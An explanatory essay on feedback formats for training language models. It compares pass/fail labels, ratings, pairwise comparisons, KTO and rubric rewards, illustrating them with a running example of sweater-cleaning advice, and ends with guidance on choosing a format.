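Even with perfectly reliable raters, neither pass-or-fail labels nor comparisons would be better for every purpose. *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* (Jourdan and Flammarion, 2026) proves that each can reveal something the other doesn't. The paper studies how fast someone can estimate an unknown number θ that determines both which samples appear and how good each one is.

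In one example, the samples come from a bell curve centered on θ and cut off at −1 and 1. Samples closer to θ are better, and a sample passes if its quality exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is so low that every sample passes, the pass/fail labels add nothing to what the samples already show about θ. But each comparison shows which side of the pair's midpoint θ is on. Suppose θ is 0.2. A sample at 0.1 beats one at 0.5, which shows that θ is below 0.3, and a sample at 0.6 beats one at −0.4, which shows that θ is above 0.1.

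The exponential distribution gives the opposite result. There, the quality of a sample x is

log θ − θx + η,

where η is a known constant, and a sample passes if this is positive. The smaller of two samples always wins whatever θ is, so comparisons reveal nothing about θ. The standard for passing does depend on it. With η = 2, samples below 2 pass if θ is 1, but only samples below about 1.35 pass if θ is 2. A passing sample of 1.5 therefore rules out θ = 2.

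In each example, the error can shrink in proportion to 1/n with n samples in the informative format, compared with 1/√n for the samples alone. A hundred times as many samples then reduce the error about a hundredfold instead of tenfold. The proofs assume error-free labels and a known formula for quality, so they don't predict how human raters would do, but they show that neither format always contains more information.

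As in the first example, if two good responses about the sweater both get a thumbs-up, the labels don't help a developer teach the model to prefer the advice to blot.

### Formats that combine the two

In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert explains that developers often collect ratings but keep them as supplementary information and train on comparisons. The UltraFeedback dataset turns ratings into comparisons by pairing high-rated responses with low-rated ones, which discards how highly each response was rated.

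Developers can instead have a judge rate several responses together, which keeps the rating scale and lets the judge compare them. But when Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini rate five papers at a time, its scores were 2.0 points too high on average, compared with 2.1 for papers rated alone. The average rose to 2.5 points when they showed it three similar papers with known scores. Those examples covered only a narrow part of the scale, so they were a poor guide to what very good or very bad papers look like.

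Written descriptions can give human raters a shared scale. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, labelers rated summaries from 1 to 7 using descriptions of what 1, 4 and 7 meant. A summary that made any claim that wasn't in the source could get at most 5 for accuracy. The first three sentences of a news article averaged 6.23 for overall quality, while the reference summaries, taken from the highlights on news sites, averaged 5.54. The researchers used the ratings to find 20 cases in a sample of 143 where the gap was at least 3 points. In 13 of these the reference summary had left out a key point, and in 10 it contained information that wasn't in the article. The opening sentences were also about 50 percent longer, and adjusting for length lowered their average to 5.68.

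In 2024, Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains a model directly on single responses labeled good or bad. KTO measures how much more likely a response is under the model being trained than under the starting model. Training pushes this measure above a reference point for good responses and below it for bad ones. They reported that KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters.

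Many of KTO's labels came from splitting preference pairs and counting the winner as good and the loser as bad. This would label advice to wash a sweater in boiling water good because it beat advice to bleach it, and label the second-best advice bad because it lost to the best. KTO can therefore use information about how good a response is on its own only if someone has judged each response against a standard. Lambert lists KTO among several alternatives to pairwise data that developers don't often use extensively.

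A rubric replaces one overall rating with a list of specific criteria for each prompt, usually checked by a language model. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) combines the results into a weighted reward. Checking whether a mathematical answer is right is a special case with one criterion. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes work in which combining rewards from checked answers and rubrics worked better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalize faulty steps in mathematical reasoning, which a reward based only on the final answer would miss if that answer was correct.

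When a rubric adds up points, a response can make up for a serious fault by meeting other criteria. Suppose a rubric for the sweater question gives one point each for naming a cleaning method, giving clear steps, suggesting a test on a hidden spot and avoiding damage to wool. A response that recommends a boiling wash with clear steps and a hidden test gets 3 out of 4. One that says only to blot with cool water gets 2. If avoiding damage is worth 3 points, the scores become 3 and 4 out of 6, and the safe response scores higher. But the developer has to foresee the danger, then either give avoiding damage enough weight or make it a requirement for every response.

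Rubrics also don't guarantee that training uses the level. The survey describes a method called QuRL, which builds rubrics from web pages and uses them as rewards in GRPO. GRPO then subtracts the group's average from each reward. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) mentions that rubrics have also been used to build preference pairs for models that handle images. The criteria may make those comparisons more accurate, but the pairs still omit the level.

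### Choosing a format

Comparisons are better when a system must choose among responses to the same prompt, especially when real differences are hard to notice in a single response. They work best when the same person judges both responses and either the styles are similar or irrelevant differences can be removed. Separate ratings or pass-or-fail labels are better for deciding whether to send a response at all, finding prompts where every response fails, or judging responses whose style might distract from their content. These ratings and labels need a clear standard and some responses that every rater scores.

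Noise can change the choice between rating single items and comparing pairs, so Shah and colleagues recommend a small trial of both formats on items with known answers. For a chatbot, the trial should include pairs of good responses and pairs of bad ones. A rater may accurately pick the better response in each pair but still be unable to tell the good pairs from the bad ones. If so, the developer needs better-informed raters or evidence of what happened after users followed the advice.
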